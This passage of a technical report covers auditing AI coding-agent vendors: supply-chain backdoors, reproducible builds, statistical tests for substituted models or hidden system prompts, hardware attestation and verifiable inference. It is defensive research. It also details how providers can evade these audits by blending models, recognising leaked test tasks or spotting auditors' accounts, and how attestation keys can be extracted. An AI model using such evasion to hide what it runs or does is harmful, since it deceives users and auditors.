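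SolarWinds, a US maker of network management software, shipped a backdoor to as many as 18,000 customers in 2020. Intruders had installed a program on the company's build server. When the product was compiling, the program replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original. The developers' source did not change, and SolarWinds signed the compiled product as usual.

Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan won the trust of the other developers of XZ Utils, a compression library used across Linux, and became a maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that let an attacker run commands through the remote-login program ssh. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as test data, but the script that unpacked it during the build was only in the release archives, from which several Linux distributions built their packages.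 The engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor by chance while looking into a small slowdown.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, suffered a milder attack. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 on npm on February 17, 2026. The only change was an installation script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate program.

In 2026 an attacker also hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) explains that the attacker planted malicious code in a cache that the release job later loaded. The code then took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 packages.

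| Attack | Signature | Provenance | Independent rebuild from the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | Valid | Would probably have been valid | Mismatch |
| XZ Utils | Valid | None for an archive made by hand | Mismatch, if done on a targeted system |
| Cline | Valid, from the registry | Missing | Mismatch |
| TanStack | Valid, from the registry | Valid | Mismatch |

In the SolarWinds attack, provenance records would have shown the correct commit and build server, because the server did start from that commit. Only a second build on a clean machine would have revealed the tampering, by producing a different hash, and only if the build was reproducible. Since the source was closed, SolarWinds or someone it trusted would have had to run that build.

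A distribution that rebuilt its XZ package from the same release archive would have got a perfect match, because both builds would have contained the backdoor. To expose it, the distribution would have had to build once from the archive and once from the repository, and compare the results. Julien Malka argues, in an article that Reproducible Builds summarizes, that bit-for-bit reproducibility could have helped to detect the attack. But the malicious script acted only during Debian or Red Hat package builds on 64-bit Intel-type processors, so a comparison on another system could have missed it.

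Auditors can also compare the archive with the repository directly, but honest archives often contain extra generated files, and the right commit can be hard to find. *VCAligner*, a study summarized by Reproducible Builds in July 2026, tried this on 2,984 Python packages. Version labels seemed to work for 85 percent of them. For the rest, auditors would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits, which the researchers reduced to under 65,000 by matching file contents.

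Requiring every archive to come with provenance from a public build job would have blocked Jia Tan's handmade archives. Jia Tan could then have added the script to the repository, but other developers might have noticed it there.

Cline's case shows that detection achieves little unless someone acts on it. Rescana, a security company, reports that a monitoring service flagged the release within 14 minutes, partly because it had no provenance. Cline replaced it almost eight hours after it was published, and by then users had downloaded it about 4,000 times. An installer that refused packages without provenance would have protected them. According to OSV, a vulnerability database, Cline has since started publishing to npm with provenance. That would stop a repeat of this attack, but not an attack like the one on TanStack.

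### When the compiler is the attacker

Even an independent rebuild relies on a compiler that hasn't been tampered with. Ken Thompson explained the danger in his 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and copies both alterations into any compiler it compiles. If they then use it to compile the compiler's clean source, the new compiler contains both alterations, although its source shows no trace of them, and copies them into later versions it compiles. A reproducible build doesn't help, because everyone who uses that compiler gets the same backdoor and the same hash.

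David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, unrelated compiler. Here *A* is the suspect compiler, *s* is its published source, *T* is the second compiler, and *C*(*s*) is the program that a compiler *C* produces from *s*.

1. Compile the source with the second compiler to get *B* = *T*(*s*). The bytes of *B* differ from those of *A*, because *T* generates different machine code, but *B* should do everything that the source says.
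2. Compile the same source with *B* to get *B*(*s*).
3. Compare *B*(*s*) with *A*(*s*), the suspect compiler's own version.

If *A* does what *s* specifies, as *B* does, then *A*(*s*) and *B*(*s*) are identical. If *A* adds a backdoor to the compilers it builds, *A*(*s*) contains the backdoor and *B*(*s*) doesn't, unless the attacker has also planted a matching backdoor in *T*. The compiler must also always produce the same output from the same input, since otherwise even a compiler without a backdoor would fail the test.

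Wheeler applied the method to GCC, the GNU C compiler, in a 2009 dissertation. b10c.me's *Matching Hashes* reports a related result for Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. The official release is built with a system called Guix, and a build with another system, Nix, produced the same hash. Both systems use GCC, so this isn't a full double-compiling test. But they build their compilers by different routes, and an attacker would have had to corrupt both routes.

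This attack is unlikely in agent clients because a vendor could hide an upload much more easily, for example behind a feature flag.

### Private rebuilds and remote configuration

Anthropic or Cursor could let outsiders check their builds without publishing any code. For each release, the vendor would deposit the source, third-party libraries, compiler and build instructions with an auditor or an escrow company. The auditor would compile everything offline on its own machines, so that the build couldn't fetch anything missing from the deposit. It would then compare the result with the official program. The auditor should download that program from an ordinary account, because the vendor could give it a special copy.

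The auditor would publish a signed statement with two hashes, one of the program and one of the deposited source. The source hash doesn't reveal the code, but a regulator who later demands the source of that release can use it to check that the vendor has handed over the same files it deposited.

Claude Code has roughly one release a day, so most of this checking would have to be automated. Someone would also have to read the source, because a matching hash doesn't show whether the code is acceptable. Vendors may find the matching difficult. Britain's centre for inspecting Huawei equipment had the source code and still struggled to match it to the shipped programs.

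Vendors that can't make their builds deterministic have other options. *Kettle* (2026) proposes attested builds, in which the processor that runs the build signs a statement about it, so nobody has to repeat the build. According to Reproducible Builds, Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus run the compiler inside a system that outputs the program along with a mathematical proof that it came from the claimed source and compiler. In principle this could work for closed source too, but producing the proof takes far more computing than compiling the program, so a client with hundreds of thousands of lines may be too large for this method for now.

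None of these measures covers instructions that the client fetches after it starts, or remote configuration, which stopped Grok Build's uploads without changing the program's hash.

Vendors could log their settings in the same way as their programs. Google's programming language Go comes close to this with its telemetry. The Go tools download a numbered public release that lists what they may report, and the developer Andrew Ayer runs a site that tracks what is on the list. An agent vendor could build its client to reject any settings that aren't in a public log. Outsiders could then see every flag value the vendor can send, including those for unannounced experiments, but not which users receive which values.

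## Statistical tests of the model and instructions behind a service

Even a client that anyone can rebuild sends its requests to a server that outsiders cannot inspect. An auditor can still question the server and, with enough answers, show that the service behaves differently from the model it claims to run. Auditors have used this method to catch resellers that charged for one model and ran a cheaper one. Showing why two services differ is harder, and testing a service run by the company that made the model is hardest.

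### Comparing two sets of answers

A model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways, and one odd answer proves little. The auditor collects many answers from the service and many from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model on their own computer, then measures how much the two sets differ.

A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a score for how similar any two answers are. Call the average score between two reference answers *RR*, between two service answers *SS*, and between one of each *RS*. Then:

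MMD² = *RR* + *SS* − 2*RS*

If the reference and the service run the same model in the same way, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

The distance between the two sets of answers is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor has to know how large a distance chance alone can produce. In a permutation test, they pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and measure the distance again. After perhaps 1,000 random splits, they conclude that the two sources differ if the original distance is larger than 95 percent of the new ones. When the sources are identical, the test raises a false alarm about 5 percent of the time.

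*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test, known as MET, that asks models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and compares the continuations character by character. According to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), MET flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. *AgentProv* also cites a survey of resellers in which 11 of the 24 services tested failed an identity check. In one case, customers who paid for GPT-5 got GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model.

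### AgentProv: the choice of tool as a fingerprint

Wang and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security research center, argue that an agent's text is a poor way to identify its model. Some agent services return only the model's tool call, without the surrounding text. Providers also add their own system prompts, which change the model's wording even if the model is the right one. AgentProv therefore uses only the model's choice of tool.

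Each test question offers the model several tools that do the same job under different names. For example, the auditor asks it to schedule a team meeting and offers `create_event`, `schedule_meeting`, `add_event` and `book_calendar_event`, all with the same description. There is no right answer, but models develop stable preferences in training. The auditor asks each of 20 such questions 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools so that a preference for the first one cannot affect the result. A reply with no tool call, or a malformed one, also counts as a choice.

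The similarity score is 1 if two replies make the same choice on the same template and 0 otherwise. With this score, the MMD formula reduces to a squared distance between frequencies:

*T* = (1/*K*²) · Σₖ Σₐ (*r*ₖₐ − *s*ₖₐ)²

Here *K* is the number of templates, and *r*ₖₐ and *s*ₖₐ are the shares of replies in which the reference and the service chose option *a* on template *k*. Suppose the meeting template gives these (invented) results:

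| Tool | Reference | Service | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_event` | 30 of 50 (0.6) | 20 of 50 (0.4) | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| `schedule_meeting` | 15 of 50 (0.3) | 20 of 50 (0.4) | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| `add_event` | 5 of 50 (0.1) | 10 of 50 (0.2) | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| `book_calendar_event` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 0.06. Dividing by *K*² = 400 gives this template's contribution to *T*, 0.00015. On its own, this gap is weak evidence, because about one shuffle in ten would produce a gap as large. But if all 20 templates looked like this, *T* would be 0.003. The shuffled values would average about 0.0012 and exceed 0.0018 less than one time in twenty, so the auditor would conclude that the service differs from the reference. Models that choose more consistently than in this example have less random variation, so a much smaller *T* can be enough to detect a difference.

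Wang and colleagues tested AgentProv on 36 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when both sets of answers came from the same model. MET also separated every pair, as did RUT, which checks how each of the service's answers ranks among the reference model's own. A full AgentProv test takes 1,000 requests and costs well under a dollar.

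The tests' results differed more when a provider had added a system prompt. Wang and colleagues gave each of five small models three system messages: a single space, a sentence telling the model to be helpful, and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The models stayed the same throughout, so any change of model that a test detected was a false alarm.

| Test | False alarms in 15 trials |
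|---|---|
| AgentProv | 1 (7 percent) |
| RUT | 8 (53 percent) |
| MET | 10 (67 percent) |

Adding a single space made MET raise an alarm for three of the five models. AgentProv clearly did better, but 15 trials are too few to estimate its alarm rate precisely. With one alarm in 15 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as 32 percent. In a further experiment, closer to how coding agents work, Wang and colleagues put instructions from an agent framework before the questions, and AgentProv raised false alarms for two of six models.

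Providers could also try to evade the test. Wang and colleagues instructed a cheaper model to imitate the expensive one and showed it examples of the right choices, but AgentProv still detected it. A small model trained on a larger one's choices passed the test on the templates used in training but failed on new ones, so auditors should keep some templates private.

The provider can evade the test more effectively by mixing the two models. If a share *m* of requests goes to the cheaper model, every difference in frequency is multiplied by *m*, and the part of *T* that comes from the substitution is multiplied by *m*². When GPT-4o-mini answered every request in place of GPT-4o, *T* was 0.000067. When it answered half of them, *T* fell to 0.000025 and the test no longer detected the substitution. This provider would still keep half of its savings, although Wang and colleagues conclude that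 evasion leaves the provider with little benefit.

### CertClaim: when an honest vendor changes its settings

All these tests compare the service with a model in one configuration. An honest vendor may use the same model but turn off its reasoning, change how randomly it picks words, or load notes about the user's project. The test then correctly detects a difference in behavior, but that difference doesn't prove that the vendor is using another model.

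In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an audit would falsely accuse an honest service. They tested the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B through a coding agent, in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows. When they compared each run with only the default configuration, they would have falsely accused the service 68.6 percent of the time. Allowing for all nine configurations reduced the rate to 1.4 percent on the same measurements. For seven other models, the rates were 5.6 to 86.8 percent with a single reference configuration and 0 to 7.1 percent with the full list.

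Collecting more data makes false accusations more common, because a larger sample makes a harmless difference easier to detect. When Lu and colleagues went from one batch of tasks to four, the average rate of false accusations with a single reference rose from 23.7 to 37.0 percent across the open-weight models. They also tried tolerating larger differences. A tolerance wide enough to clear every honest configuration also cleared all three altered versions of Qwen3.5-27B that they examined, because one honest change, turning reasoning off, affected the agent's behavior more than the alterations did.

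CertClaim starts from a list of the configurations the vendor may use. The auditor runs the claimed model in each one and records how it behaves. They then give the service coding tasks through a harness they control, and measure behavior such as how often it runs tests and how many calls it makes. They also send it questions outside the coding sessions. For each configuration, they compare the service's behavior with the recorded behavior and calculate a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the service were running the claimed model in that configuration. They reject the vendor's claim only if no configuration on the list fits.

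One configuration has to explain all the evidence. Suppose there are two permitted configurations and two kinds of evidence, with these invented *p*-values:

| Configuration | Coding tasks | Separate questions | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

For each configuration, the combined value is twice the smaller of the two values, because the auditor had two chances to find a difference. Both combined values are below 0.05, so CertClaim rejects the claim. An auditor who considered each kind of evidence separately would clear the service, because the coding results are consistent with reasoning off (0.40) and the answers to the questions are consistent with the default (0.30), even though a service cannot be in both configurations at once.

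Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim on eight models in 18 combinations of model, harness and set of tasks. It detected every substitute in 16 of them and 80 percent in the other two, both of which used the coding model Devstral. They also tested their own version of AgentProv, written from the published description. It wrongly flagged 50.9 to 83.3 percent of honest services, depending on the model.

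That is far from the 7 percent Wang and colleagues reported. Much of the gap probably comes from changes they did not test, such as turning reasoning off. But in the rerun, AgentProv also raised false alarms for 20 percent of honest services in their default configuration. Lu and colleagues suspect that a model's answers vary from one session to the next. For the open-weight models, Wang and colleagues checked for false alarms by splitting each model's answers in half, which could hide such variation. Until someone settles this, an alarm from AgentProv alone is a weak basis for an accusation.

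CertClaim depends on a complete list of permitted configurations. Lu and colleagues ran some harmless configurations that were not on their lists but left them out of every result, so we don't know how often an honest vendor would be wrongly accused over an unlisted change. A longer list lowers that risk but makes it easier for a dishonest vendor to pass off a substitute as a permitted configuration. Lu and colleagues also prove that no test that limits false accusations can reliably catch a substitute that behaves almost like a permitted configuration. Catching 95 percent of substitutes with at most 5 percent false accusations takes at least 1.62/*δ* observations, where *δ* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much a single observation helps to tell the two apart. For a *δ* of 0.001, that is 1,620 observations. In their experiments, CertClaim mostly missed versions of Devstral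 blended with up to a quarter of its predecessor.

Providers can also evade CertClaim by mixing models, though less effectively. When a cheaper model answered 30 percent of the calls to GPT-5.6 Sol, CertClaim detected only half of the cases, and running more tasks did not help. A provider might also recognize the test. Detection of a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money, fell from 100 to 15 percent when the original model answered half of the separate questions. Given ten leaked tests, a simple classifier could identify the artificial coding tasks almost perfectly. Auditors should use tasks based on real bug reports instead, because the classifier could hardly distinguish them from other reports on the same projects.

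The results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have another weakness. Lu and colleagues reached these models through a commercial gateway, a company that resells access, and acknowledge that its labels don't prove which model answered. CertClaim could tell the gateway's products apart in these experiments, but the reference came from the kind of service the test is meant to check.

Five of the seven researchers, including both lead authors, list an affiliation with StepFun, a Chinese company that develops AI models. Model vendors benefit from a test that rarely leads to accusations against them. However, none of the models in the study is StepFun's, and the argument against using a single reference can be checked without trusting the researchers. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025), published a year earlier, has a similar idea. It compares answers against a set of rewordings that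 the user considers equivalent, so a harmless rewording doesn't count as a difference.

### Testing for a particular system prompt

The same statistics can test whether a service uses a particular system prompt. Unlike prompt extraction, this doesn't rely on the model to recite its instructions. Levin and colleagues published such a test in 2025 under the title *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, for companies that suspect someone has copied their prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, set out its steps:

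1. Choose some questions and ask each one several times, both of the service and of the same model running the known prompt.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the embeddings for each side and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two sides many times and recalculate the similarity.
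5. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, conclude that the prompts differ.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for political or religious bias that a company might hide in its prompt. They compared neutral and biased prompts on four models. One biased prompt was xAI's published Grok 4 prompt, which they had rewritten from a conservative Christian viewpoint. Across all their experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised false alarms on 5 of 196 unchanged ones. It detected nearly all of the biased prompts about conspiracy theories, even though those prompts told the model not to mention its beliefs and the questions didn't ask about the theories.

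An auditor could use this test to check a published prompt by sending it to the model through the vendor's API and comparing the answers with those from the vendor's app. The test might have flagged xAI's public files in July 2025, which were missing a line about political correctness. But Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can trigger it. For Claude's apps, it would probably report a difference every time, because Anthropic says that it publishes only one version of the core prompt. A reported difference would not show the auditor what the missing text says. If the test finds no difference, the prompts may still differ in ways that the chosen questions didn't reveal.

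Counting tokens is a simpler way to detect added text. Services usually report how many tokens they processed because they charge by the token. If the program that splits text into tokens for the model (its tokenizer) is public, the auditor can count the tokens in their own message and compare the result with the reported count. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and 44 percent of the counts did not match what the model's official message format would produce. Nine services reported a constant surplus.

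| Extra tokens | Services |
|---|---|
| 25 | Llama-3.2-3B |
| 12 | Mixtral-8x22B |
| 7 | Gemma-3n-E4B |
| 6 | Hunyuan-A13B |
| 1 | Five others |

Wang and colleagues treat all nine as signs of a hidden prompt. That is plausible for 25 tokens, which is enough for a sentence or two, but a single token can hardly contain an instruction and is more likely a formatting quirk. The count also doesn't show what a hidden prompt contains, and a provider that wanted to hide its prompt could subtract the prompt's tokens from the reported number.

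They then used the counts to interpret the other tests. On nine OpenRouter services, five of them with extra tokens, MET found a difference in eight, RUT in seven and AgentProv in two. AgentProv flagged the service with 25 extra tokens and one with none. This fits their argument that text-based tests react to added prompts, but nobody outside the companies behind the services knows which model each one used, so the comparison can't show which test was right.

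Some hidden instructions can be detected without a reference for comparison. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for providers that secretly make answers longer to charge for more tokens. The test sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. An ordinary service writes much more when asked. The request has less effect on a service that already pushes the model to write at length, so a small increase is suspicious. In laboratory tests on four models, this method caught 85.1 percent of manipulated services on average, with under 2 percent false alarms. It flagged seven of 15 commercial services.

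Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed step that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, and they could not look inside the services, so those seven are not proven cases of fraud. But auditors can use their approach on a vendor's own service, because it compares the service only with itself.

### Testing the vendor itself

An auditor can run the reference copy of an open-weight model on their own hardware, but the only trusted copy of Claude or GPT is on the vendor's servers. Comparing a service with the vendor's copy works well for checking resellers. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter with the same models bought from OpenAI and found no difference. But if OpenAI quietly replaced one of them everywhere with a cheaper model, the reference would change too, and the test would still find no difference.

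The auditor can at least compare the vendor's own products, for example by sending identical requests through a Claude Code subscription and Anthropic's paid API. A difference in the responses would suggest that subscribers get a different model or different settings. The auditor would then have to rule out harmless explanations, such as a lower reasoning effort.

They can also compare a service with its own past, which would help against careless vendors as well as dishonest ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 before anyone found them, and that at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. By the *m*² rule, a change affecting that share of requests gives less than 3 percent of the signal of a complete replacement, so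 a small daily test could easily have missed it.

Chauvin and colleagues made such monitoring cheap by looking for questions where the model gives two possible first words of its answer almost exactly the same score. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, as low as possible. At temperature *τ*, the ratio of the two words' probabilities is e^(*d*/*τ*), where *d* is the difference between their scores. If the scores are tied, each word comes up half the time. If a small change to the model makes *d* equal to 0.05, the split at a temperature of 1 moves only to about 51 to 49. At 0.01, the ratio is e⁵, or about 148, and one word comes up more than 99 percent of the time.

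To find such questions, the auditor sends random inputs three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services tested. Monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier methods that use only the text of the answers. Some services also reveal the probability the model gave to each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to detect a single step of additional training from one token of output per request.

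An alarm from this kind of monitoring shows only that something changed, which could be the model, the system prompt, or just new hardware or software on the server. The auditor would then have to look for an announcement that explains the change. A vendor that had served the cheaper model from the start would never trigger an alarm.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5 percent level would raise about 18 a year on a service that never changed. Lu and colleagues give a way to combine repeated tests that avoids this problem. In one version, the auditor calculates 0.5/√*p* after each test, multiplies the results together, and raises the alarm only if the product reaches 20. Two tests with a *p*-value of 0.01 give 5 each, and their product of 25 is enough to raise the alarm. A test with a *p*-value of 0.5 gives 0.71, which lowers the product. If each test uses fresh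 tasks and fresh reference data, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5 percent, however long the auditor continues.

As with network captures, the test has to trigger the behavior. A request to schedule a meeting will never set off Anthropic's switch to an older model for flagged cybersecurity tasks. To check whether Anthropic always announces that switch, the auditor would have to send requests that the classifiers flag, and compare the answers with those the older model gives when selected directly. An account that sends hundreds of such requests might be suspended before the auditor has enough answers.

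## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof of what the server runs

A statistical test cannot expose a vendor that has served a cheaper model everywhere from the start. Remote attestation instead uses evidence from the server, whose processor signs a statement of which software the server has loaded. The user's device checks that statement before sending any data.

### The chain from processor to client

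Attestation begins when the server starts. The processor hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running measurement:

*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*c*ᵢ))

Here *c*ᵢ is the *i*-th piece of software. Changing or reordering any piece changes the final measurement. This step assumes the measurement includes everything that affects the server's behavior. If it leaves out a settings file, the operator can edit that file without changing the measurement.

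The processor then signs the measurement with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. In the scheme that *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes for relays between users and model vendors, the signed statement also contains a fresh random number and the server's encryption key. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old statement, and the encryption key ties the statement to the current connection. These protections depend on nobody having copied the signing key out of the chip.

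Next, the client checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a transparency log. This helps only if the client refuses unlisted measurements and someone has examined the software behind the listed ones. A valid statement shows that the server loaded a particular program, but that program might copy every prompt.

If everything matches, the client encrypts its data with the server's key and sends it. The last assumption is that the attested program keeps the data and its own decryption key inside the protected part of the machine.

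In 2025, several research groups showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on Intel and AMD processors with fairly cheap equipment, and in some cases extract the signing keys. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. That answer is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers but less reassuring in an audit, because the vendor under suspicion owns the machines or rents them from a business partner. With an extracted key, the vendor could sign a statement that a server is running the approved software when it is running something else.

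### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The fullest deployed example is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose software measurements are publicly logged can read it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describe what outsiders can inspect.

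| Part of the system | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Measurements of all code | A public, append-only log |
| Program files | Every production build, within 90 days of its log entry |
| Startup firmware | Included with the program files, unencrypted |
| Source code | Selected security components, under a limited-use license |
| A server to experiment on | A virtual version that runs on a Mac, with demonstration models |

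In the virtual version, researchers can start any published release, send it requests, and modify and debug the software. They can also check that the log is consistent.

Apple left general-purpose logging out of these servers, and only log entries and metrics in a predefined format can leave them. The source code of the filtering program is public. An auditor looking for a leak therefore has far less to search than on an ordinary server. The load balancers sit outside the protected system but cannot decrypt requests. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it hard for Apple to steer one person's requests to a doctored server.

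Most of the source code is closed, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the program files. A device may send data to a new release up to 90 days before anyone outside Apple can inspect it. Outsiders cannot open the hardware either, and Apple makes both the processor that signs the statement and the phone that checks it. An outside observer monitors how Apple checks new servers. Apple also commissions quarterly audit reports on that process, but it notes that the auditor gives no opinion on its AI services.

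Publishing the software has already exposed a serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry (not the error-tracking service), describes how a researcher found it in the virtual version. Anyone who could supply a server's startup configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect the server's telemetry. In the published source, the function that should have checked part of this configuration was empty. The researcher received $150,000. The operator normally supplies the configuration, so the flaw arguably weakened Apple's promise that even its own staff cannot get around the protections. Attestation could not have revealed the flaw to users, because the flaw was in the approved software.

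In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, where it uses Intel processors and NVIDIA's AI chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak user data must have attestations from at least two independent manufacturers, and a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. A single stolen key would therefore no longer be enough to fake a server. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and promised researchers access to live servers.

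### Similar services and their reviews

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a comparable system for tasks such as summarizing messages. Meta hired two security companies to examine it before launch, and heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities in their reports. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 of them, including eight rated high severity. In one of the eight, the attestation did not guarantee freshness, so the client could not be sure that a statement was current. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta has patched the flaws that compromised WhatsApp's privacy, and warns that every input left out of the measurement can become a vulnerability.

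Google's Private AI Compute gave outsiders less to check when it opened in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), its servers verified each other against reference values internal to Google. Google published hashes of the server programs, which let outsiders see that a program had changed but not what it did. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing selected parts of the system. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google has since published new audit results and a tamper-proof record of its server software.

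Smaller vendors sell attested services too. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added attestation to its Model Vault in September 2026. An Intel service confirms that each server matches the approved configuration, and Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check it for logging. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, could not establish whether the check happens on every request or only when the server starts. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, but a client that waits for that report can detect a problem only after sending its data.

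sol pbc runs an attested model for its journal app and publishes a list of the system's weaknesses. The open-source app contains the accepted measurements, so the company cannot change them without releasing a new version to everyone. But *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) acknowledges that no independent party has rebuilt the server image or audited the design. An older image with two known security flaws was also still serving users while their apps updated.

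### Attesting a server-side harness

Apple, Meta and Google designed their services for phones and chat apps, but the method could also cover a harness like Cursor's, which assembles the final prompt on the vendor's servers. The vendor would build one measured image containing the prompt templates, the code that fills them in, and the code that chooses a model. Any change to a template would then change the measurement and require a new log entry.

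A vendor that changes its prompts often, or wants to keep them secret, could leave the templates out of the image. The measured code would then reject any template without a matching hash in the log. Outsiders could guess a short template and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the vendor would combine the template *t* with a long random value *r* and log *H*(*t*, *r*). NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed Meta's service, reports that the service's public log, kept by the internet company Cloudflare, already includes hashes of the prompts.

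Each answer could come with a signed receipt containing the measurement, the template's hash, the model's name, and hashes of the request and the answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a public safety program wraps an agent with secret instructions and the signed statement covers the program, the input and the response.

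If the templates were public, users could confirm the exact prompt behind an answer. When xAI ran Grok in July 2025 with a line that was missing from its published prompts, the hashes would not have matched. If the routing code were public, outsiders could check that it displays a notice whenever it sends a flagged request to an older model, as Anthropic promises for Opus 5. By reading the operating system and libraries as well as the harness, they could also check that nothing in the image stores prompts or sends them anywhere except to the model. That would support a promise of zero data retention for this part of the service.

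If the templates were secret, users would learn much less. The log would show when the vendor changed a template and how many versions it had approved. Two users with different hashes on their receipts would know they were in different experiments, but not what either prompt contained. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests having a language model read secret code inside a protected machine and publish a score. The score would be only as accurate as the model's reading, and a vendor with access to the same model could keep adjusting its code until it passed.

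Receipts without attested hardware would be even weaker. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing requests to AI services and their answers, explicitly does not try to prove that there are no hidden prompts. The signature shows only that the key holder signed the record.

Attestation does not cover systems outside the measured image. A load balancer that decrypts a request before passing it on can keep a copy. Grok Build's repository uploads went to a separate storage service, so even perfect attestation of the model server would not have revealed them.

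### Proving which model ran

Verifiable computation lets a server prove that it ran a particular calculation without revealing all the data involved. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models because they consider attested AI chips hard to adopt. They put the slowdown from attestation at about 20 percent on NVIDIA's H100 and object that only certain NVIDIA hardware supports it. Google now has an AI chip that supports attestation too, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, so the second objection is weaker than it was.

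An IMMACULATE audit has four steps:

1. The vendor publishes a hash of its model in full numerical precision.
2. While answering each request, the server records the scores from which it picks each token. It returns a hash of this record with the answer.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's. After receiving an answer, the auditor asks for a proof.
4. The server reruns the request on the full-precision model, forcing it to make the same token choices, and proves how far the recorded scores are from the recomputed ones.

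The proof measures a distance because rounding errors make even honest runs differ slightly. The main measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 in 0.017 percent of cases when the server was honest, 1.7 percent when it used a cheaper 8-bit format, and 11 percent when it used the smaller 8B model.

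Auditing one answer is often not enough to catch a vendor cheating. With a threshold that should wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000, the method caught at least 42 percent of answers from a substituted model but as few as 1.3 percent of those in the 8-bit format. Guo and colleagues extrapolated the false alarm rate because they had too few requests to measure it. If a vendor cheats on 10 percent of requests and the method catches 1 percent of the cheated answers, one audit in 1,000 succeeds on average. By the 3/*n* rule, the auditor then needs about 3,000 audits for a 95 percent chance of catching the vendor at least once.

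Recording the scores reduced server throughput by 0.3 to 1.0 percent. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. At the higher figure, 3,000 proofs would take as long as 2.7 million ordinary answers, which is little for a service that handles billions a day. The auditor sees only the hashes and the distribution of distances, not the model's parameters, its architecture or the recorded scores.

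Guo and colleagues describe their system as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype produces its proofs inside a protected Intel processor. It therefore still depends on attestation, though no longer on special AI chips. Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need for attestation but take much more computation. The published hash also commits the vendor to one model but doesn't prove that it is the advertised one, so a vendor could commit to a cheaper model from the start and pass every audit.

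IMMACULATE also does not cover the harness. The auditor needs the whole prompt to check the proof, so the method does not work if the system prompt is secret. The vendor could perhaps publish a hash of that prompt and make the text one of the proof's hidden inputs. Even then, the method assumes that the vendor cheats to save money, does so on at least 10 percent of requests, and cannot recognize the auditor. A vendor that gave hidden instructions to a few accounts would probably escape detection.

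### Why agents are harder to attest

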